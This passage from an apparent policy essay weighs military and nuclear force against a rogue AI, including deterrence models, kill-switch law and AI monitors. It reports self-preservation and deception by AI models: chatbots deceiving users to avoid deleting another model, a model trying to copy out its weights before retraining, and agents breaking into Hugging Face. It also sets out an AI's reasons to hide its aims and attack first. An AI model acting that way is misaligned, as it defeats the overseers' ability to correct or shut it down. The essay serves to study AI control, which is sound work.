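A president might instead claim a constitutional power to defend the country from sudden attack. Two Supreme Court decisions from 1952 suggest how the argument might go. In the first, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. In the second, it held that the government owed no compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had destroyed to stop the advancing Japanese from using them. The data centre's owner would rely on the first case and government lawyers on the second, but a court would not decide between them until after the building had been destroyed.

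The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better guide to the practical difficulty. Vice President Dick Cheney, who said he had the President's approval, authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission concluded that he did so after 10:10 that morning, but the last of the four hijacked planes had crashed at 10:03. The order reached the regional air defence commanders at 10:31, but they did not pass it on to the pilots then circling Washington and New York. By then everyone agreed that there was an emergency, and the targets were aircraft that people could see.

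The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered attacks abroad without asking it. Justice Department lawyers have accepted this if an attack serves an important national interest and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. They used that reasoning for air strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A single strike on a data centre in a weak state might well meet this test. A strike in China or Russia would be much harder to defend, because the risk of escalation makes it look more like war.

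The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. If Congress does not approve, the forces must normally withdraw within 60 days, with up to 30 more to do so safely. An attack lasting an hour would be over before either deadline.

### Nuclear launch authority

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The President would normally speak to senior advisers and commanders over a secure line, then choose from prepared plans and confirm his or her identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre sends the order to the launch crews, who check that it is authentic. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes of the order.

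These checks confirm that the order came from the President, but they don't test the evidence behind it. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then in charge of the nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and help to find a lawful alternative. But military lawyers would have no precedent for a nuclear attack against software, and they might have only minutes to advise on it.

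A HEMP attack on an AI would also be a first use of nuclear weapons, since no other state would have fired any. Senator Edward Markey and other members of Congress have introduced bills that would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike, but none has become law.

The President can launch nuclear weapons within minutes only by using plans that officers have worked out in advance for war with other states. Acting against an AI would take longer without a suitable plan. A campaign of 50 or more high-altitude bursts, timed so that each one worked and other governments understood what was happening, would need its own plan, and no government is known to have one.

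In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover where those humans get their information. Because the US President can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, a false report that convinced the President alone could lead to one.

### A test that counts deaths

One version of the formula for when force makes sense counts only deaths. It also splits *R*, the harm from other states' reactions, into the chance *r* that the attack starts a nuclear war and the number *W* who would die in that war. Force then lowers the expected number of deaths only if

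*p* × *q* × *H* > *D* + *r* × *W*

As before, *p* is the chance that the AI would cause a catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that force would prevent it. *H* is now the number of deaths from the catastrophe, and *D* is the number from the attack itself.

All the inputs here are invented. *p* is 0.1 and *H* is 8,000 million, which is everyone alive. The attack kills 50 million people directly and has a 0.1 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 1,000 million. Its expected death toll is then 50 million + 0.1 × 1,000 million, or 150 million. The first two rows of the table use these inputs with different values of *q*, and the last two each change one further input.

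| Inputs | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused | Does force pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1 | 80 million | 150 million | No |
| *q* = 0.5 | 400 million | 150 million | Yes |
| *q* = 0.5, but *p* = 0.03 | 120 million | 150 million | No |
| *q* = 0.5, but *r* = 0.4 | 400 million | 450 million | No |

Nobody in a crisis could tell a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 3 per cent one, yet whether to strike depends on the difference. Officials could easily find numbers to support whichever choice they already preferred.

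The sum also treats *p* and *q* as independent, but the most dangerous AI is probably the hardest to stop. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI is extremely capable and certain to cause a catastrophe, and that otherwise it is harmless. Force would stop the harmless version 55 per cent of the time but the capable one only 5 per cent of the time. The average *q* is then 50 per cent, which gives a total of 400 million deaths prevented. But stopping a harmless AI saves nobody, so the real benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 8,000 million, or 40 million, and the attack fails the test.

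If milder measures are available, an attack should be compared with them rather than with doing nothing. If a power cut had a 40 per cent chance of working and killed almost nobody, it would prevent about 320 million expected deaths. The attack in the second row prevents 400 million but causes 150 million, for a net reduction of 250 million. The power cut would therefore be the better choice, even though it is less likely to succeed.

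The formula leaves out time. An hour spent checking the evidence might reveal a false alarm, or it might let the AI escape. The formula also does not distinguish between people an AI kills and people a government kills on purpose, many of them in countries that had no part in the decision. Many people think that difference matters a great deal, even when the totals favour the attack.

A government that adopted the formula as a standing rule would also have to accept mistaken attacks. With *q* at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula permits force as soon as *p* exceeds 3.75 per cent. If officials attacked whenever *p* was just above that level, and their estimates were accurate, about 26 in every 27 attacks would be against an AI that would never have caused a catastrophe. Each attack would kill 50 million people and carry a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war.

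## Whether the threat restrains an AI or falsely reassures people

Nuclear-armed states hope that the threat of using their weapons will be enough to prevent a war. If the threat of military force could restrain an AI in the same way, the option might be worth keeping even though an actual attack would be hard to justify. But keeping it might also do harm, even if it is never used, by persuading people that somebody can always stop an out-of-control AI.

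### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by threatening consequences if they do. The target has to perceive the threat, believe that the other side would carry it out, and value something it would then lose. It also has to expect to be safe if it complies, because otherwise it gains nothing by complying.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would deter a powerful rogue AI. They wrote the paper at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Even military force, they add, may lose its effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing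 power or energy.

They write in one passage that such an AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", and in another that it cannot be coerced by the threat of retaliation. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because they describe the AI as self-preserving, and a system that tries to preserve itself has something to lose, at least until it has a copy somewhere safe.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He argues that an AI considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if people had credible ways to contain it and had closed off the easiest routes to power. It might then have to depend on methods that often fail, such as persuading people to help. He limits the claim to adversarial AI, since an accident involves no plan to deter. Neither paper tests its claim by experiment.

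The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Generous and colleagues are mostly describing an AI that has already escaped and secured what it needs, while Gruetzemacher is describing one that has not yet tried to escape. A threat is much more likely to restrain the AI that Gruetzemacher describes.

### Would an AI believe it?

A language model can learn about a threat, and why the threat is weak, from its training data or the internet. Vermeer's doubts about a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) are public, and so are the legal obstacles to cutting off a data centre's power.

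Generous and colleagues want stronger secrecy for this reason. They complain that developers train AI on the practices used to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it, which they compare to giving war plans to an adversary. But a threat that nobody mentions can't deter anyone. Nuclear states handle the same problem by disclosing that their missile submarines exist but hiding where they are. A government could likewise announce that it had physical shutdown switches and keep the details off any computer that an AI might read.

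Convincing an AI that leaders would act is harder, because the worst measures would kill so many of their own citizens. An AI good at predicting people might expect leaders to hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher thinks the stockpiles of food and medicine he recommends would also make the threat more believable. In the earlier example, a HEMP attack that killed 300 million people passed the test when *p* × *q* was above 3.75 per cent. If preparation cut the deaths to 100 million, the threshold would fall to 1.25 per cent.

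By the same reasoning, the most believable threats are the least destructive. Switching off one data centre costs money and kills hardly anyone, so an AI would have little reason to think people were bluffing.

### What an AI has to lose

Most people fear death, but an AI need not mind its own destruction. The threat of destruction would restrain it only if being destroyed would stop it from achieving its aims. An AI with a copy elsewhere might lose very little, and one with no lasting aims would have nothing to lose.

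Some tests suggest that current models act as if shutdown or deletion mattered. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. It is unclear whether this behaviour reflects a stable aim or imitation of stories about AI in the training data.

Suppose, though, that an AI does have lasting aims. Let *G* be the value to it of a successful takeover, *s* its chance of success, and *V* the value of complying. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, then an attempt is worthwhile when

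*s* × *G* > *V*

If *G* were 100 and *V* were 20, to use invented values, the AI would try only if its chance of success was above 20 per cent. Measures that cut that chance from 30 to 10 per cent would deter it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and Gruetzemacher describes the same effect.

The other kind, deterrence by punishment, works by making failure worse. It has little to add here. An AI that fails already loses everything when people switch it off and delete its weights, and a nuclear weapon can't take away more than that. Bigger weapons would deter an AI only if they made its success less likely, which they would seldom do better than power switches and police. (A government could threaten something else the AI valued, but if it valued human lives there would be less need to threaten it.)

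### Being spared

The weakest part of the analogy with nuclear deterrence is the promise of safety in return for compliance. Countries that refrain from attacking can expect to survive, but developers routinely retire AI models and replace them, however well they behave. Gruetzemacher warns that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. In the formula, if *V* falls from 20 to 1, a 1 per cent chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

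Developers could offer AI systems a better outcome than destruction. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Storing weights costs little, but the promise conflicts with neutralisation, where the safest course is to erase every copy. A government would need to say which systems it would store and which it would destroy, and then keep its word.

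A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is particularly bad at sparing AIs that comply, because it would hit the computers running them along with those running the rogue one. An AI that expected such an attack because of another AI's actions would gain nothing by behaving well.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein focus on this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They discuss AI systems that are about as capable as people and have long-term goals that people do not share. They argue that, by default, humans would want to switch off or retrain such a system, the system would expect this, and each side would have a reason to disable the other first.

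They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does best by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did. The payoffs below are invented but have that structure. In each pair, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans hold back, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1 each.

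Suppose the threat of military retaliation as a last resort cuts the AI's payoff for attacking peaceful humans from 4 to 2. Holding back then becomes its better choice, provided the humans are peaceful. But if the AI thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that they will attack it anyway, it still does better by attacking first. Even retaliation that cuts the payoff to zero raises that threshold only to 75 per cent. A government that intends to delete a misaligned AI as soon as it finds one is therefore in a poor position to deter it.

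The weapon can even make matters worse. If it improves humans' chances of winning by striking first, the AI has more reason to expect a first strike.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade, and an attacker would lose the future profits. Suppose trade raises the payoff for mutual restraint in the table from 3 to 5. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but attack is still the best reply to an attack, so each side needs some reason to trust the other. A long series of small bargains could help build that trust.

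There are two good objections to the argument. The game treats "the AI" as one player with settled goals, but real copies might disagree with each other, and no copy could make promises for the rest. The game also assumes that the AI has a serious chance of winning. A present-day system that attacked humanity would lose, so its payoff for attacking would be much lower. Both objections weaken the case for expecting war by default, but divisions among the copies would also make a truce harder to keep.

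An AI that owns property can buy chips, which would make it more resilient and so harder for people to stop later. If its abilities keep growing, it may at some point gain more by taking everything than by trading. Advocates of trade can appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can profit from exchange even when one of them is better at everything. But this principle only compares trade with no trade, so it doesn't show that trade is better than conquest.

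Rejecting legal rights for AI still leaves the problem they are meant to solve. Without some credible promise of safety, a threat gives a misaligned AI no reason to come forward.

### Reasons to hide or act early

An AI that expects to be destroyed if people discover its aims has a reason to hide them and to place copies of itself elsewhere before anyone looks. The earlier experiment with Claude 3 Opus is some evidence of this, because the model often tried to copy out its weights when it expected retraining. The conditions were artificial, and the model faced retraining rather than bombing. But it could not avoid retraining by behaving well, and under the theory, a threat is dangerous when good behavior cannot avert it.

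In a separate paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), Goldstein applies the usual explanations of war between states to conflict between humans and AI. Wars can start because each side misjudges the other's strength, and an AI's abilities are hard to measure even when it isn't hiding them. They can also start because power is shifting and neither side can credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage.

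Public preparations against an AI would shift power away from it, which could give it a reason to act before they are complete. If new shutdown switches would cut an AI's chance of success from 30 per cent to 10, and the government announces that they will be ready in two years, the AI has a reason to act before then. It might still wait if it expected its successors to be more capable and to share its aims. Governments could largely avoid the problem by installing the switches before announcing them, and before anyone trains a system able to exploit the delay.

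### Trump's "little gear"

A threat has to be public to deter an AI, so citizens and politicians hear it too. Some already believe that there is a way to stop AI. In September 2026 President Trump said that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear."

Trump was speaking to Bev Turner of the British broadcaster GB News and, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, answering a question about whether AI might one day threaten humanity. Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026), a transcript dated 2 September, shows that Turner had asked him shortly before whether the future with AI concerned him. He answered "No" and added that AI's negatives would be "straightened out".

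In the reported remark, he most likely meant an off switch of some kind, though there is no sign that he had a particular device in mind. The remark doesn't refer to nuclear weapons. It continues with "Boom" and an imagined complaint, "I really don't like that robot", which sounds like someone switching off a single machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) took it as a hint at kill-switch technology. That fits his earlier support for an AI kill switch, which the Future of Life Institute had welcomed.

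Trump later pointed to other safeguards. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reported that he wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Those powers apply to the people who run the companies, so they would be little use against an AI that had already left the companies' computers.

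The same day, he told a conference by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", but he also said that "we have to be a little bit careful" (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). Vice President JD Vance acknowledged risks but said he didn't think Americans "should be scared of anything" (JC Post, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*, 2026).

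The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he'd stop AI destroying humanity* (2026) includes a post in which Senator Bernie Sanders replied that no "little gear" would protect humanity from an uncontrolled AI. He wanted a pause in development. Axios agrees with him on the narrow technical point that no single red button exists, because a strong AI runs on many machines.

The systems that companies are building instead have had mixed results. OpenAI's new monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten tests and missed half of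 the 40 in all ten.

### Who has mentioned force

Public figures have previously talked about stopping an AI by cutting its power. In a 2016 interview with Wired, President Barack Obama joked that if AI became dangerous, "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, said in 2024 that people should think seriously about unplugging a system that could improve itself.

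Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, came closer to the military option in 2025. He said that an AI able to improve itself, set its own goals and acquire its own resources could require military-grade intervention to stop. He meant this as a warning against building such a system. Schmidt's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction includes strikes on data centres, but its purpose is to restrain rival states.

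Congress has concentrated on civil powers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it if a system could cause catastrophic harm. This power would help if a developer refused to act, but a developer can shut down only the copies it controls.

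### Does a last resort weaken prevention?

People who feel insured sometimes take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Similarly, voters, companies or officials may do less to prevent a loss of control over AI if they believe the armed forces could deal with it.

If the last resort is unreliable, even slight complacency could cancel its benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent and that force would prevent one such catastrophe in ten, which lowers the chance to 1.8 per cent. If people then relax and the underlying chance rises above about 2.2 per cent, the overall chance passes the original 2 per cent, and everyone is worse off than if the option had never existed, even without counting anyone killed in the attack. If force worked half the time, the underlying chance could double before the benefit disappeared.

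Trump's case is weak evidence that the threat falsely reassures people. He spoke of a "little gear" and rejected calls for more oversight within the same two weeks, but his resistance to oversight is older than the remark. The Korea Times points out that he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight after returning to office in 2025. He also gives other reasons for his resistance, above all competition with China. And if he thinks an AI takeover is a hoax, he doesn't need a last resort to feel safe.

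The effect could also work through budgets. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is easier to agree on than slowing AI development. A politician could accept that argument and fund food stockpiles instead of making harder decisions, although Gruetzemacher wants incident planning as well as prevention.

The reply is that people often plan for failure without giving up on prevention. Towns have both fire brigades and building codes. Climate research offers a more direct test, because critics make the same complaint about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, by Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016), describes an experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned about the technique did more to offset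 carbon emissions than those who did not. Perhaps hearing that experts were considering something so drastic made the problem seem more serious.

That result shows that moral hazard doesn't always occur, but it concerns individuals and a different danger, so it can't establish how governments or AI companies would behave. Companies have a stronger motive to believe in a backstop, because prevention slows down their products.

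Detailed planning may be less likely to cause complacency than vague confidence is. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise left many players pessimistic, and Vermeer's analysis of high-altitude electromagnetic pulses offers little reassurance either. A politician who has heard only that there is "always" something to stop an AI has not been given these reasons for doubt. Officials who mention a last resort in public could reduce complacency by saying how much damage it would do and how likely they think it is to fail, but the more openly they say this, the less their threat will deter an AI that reads it.
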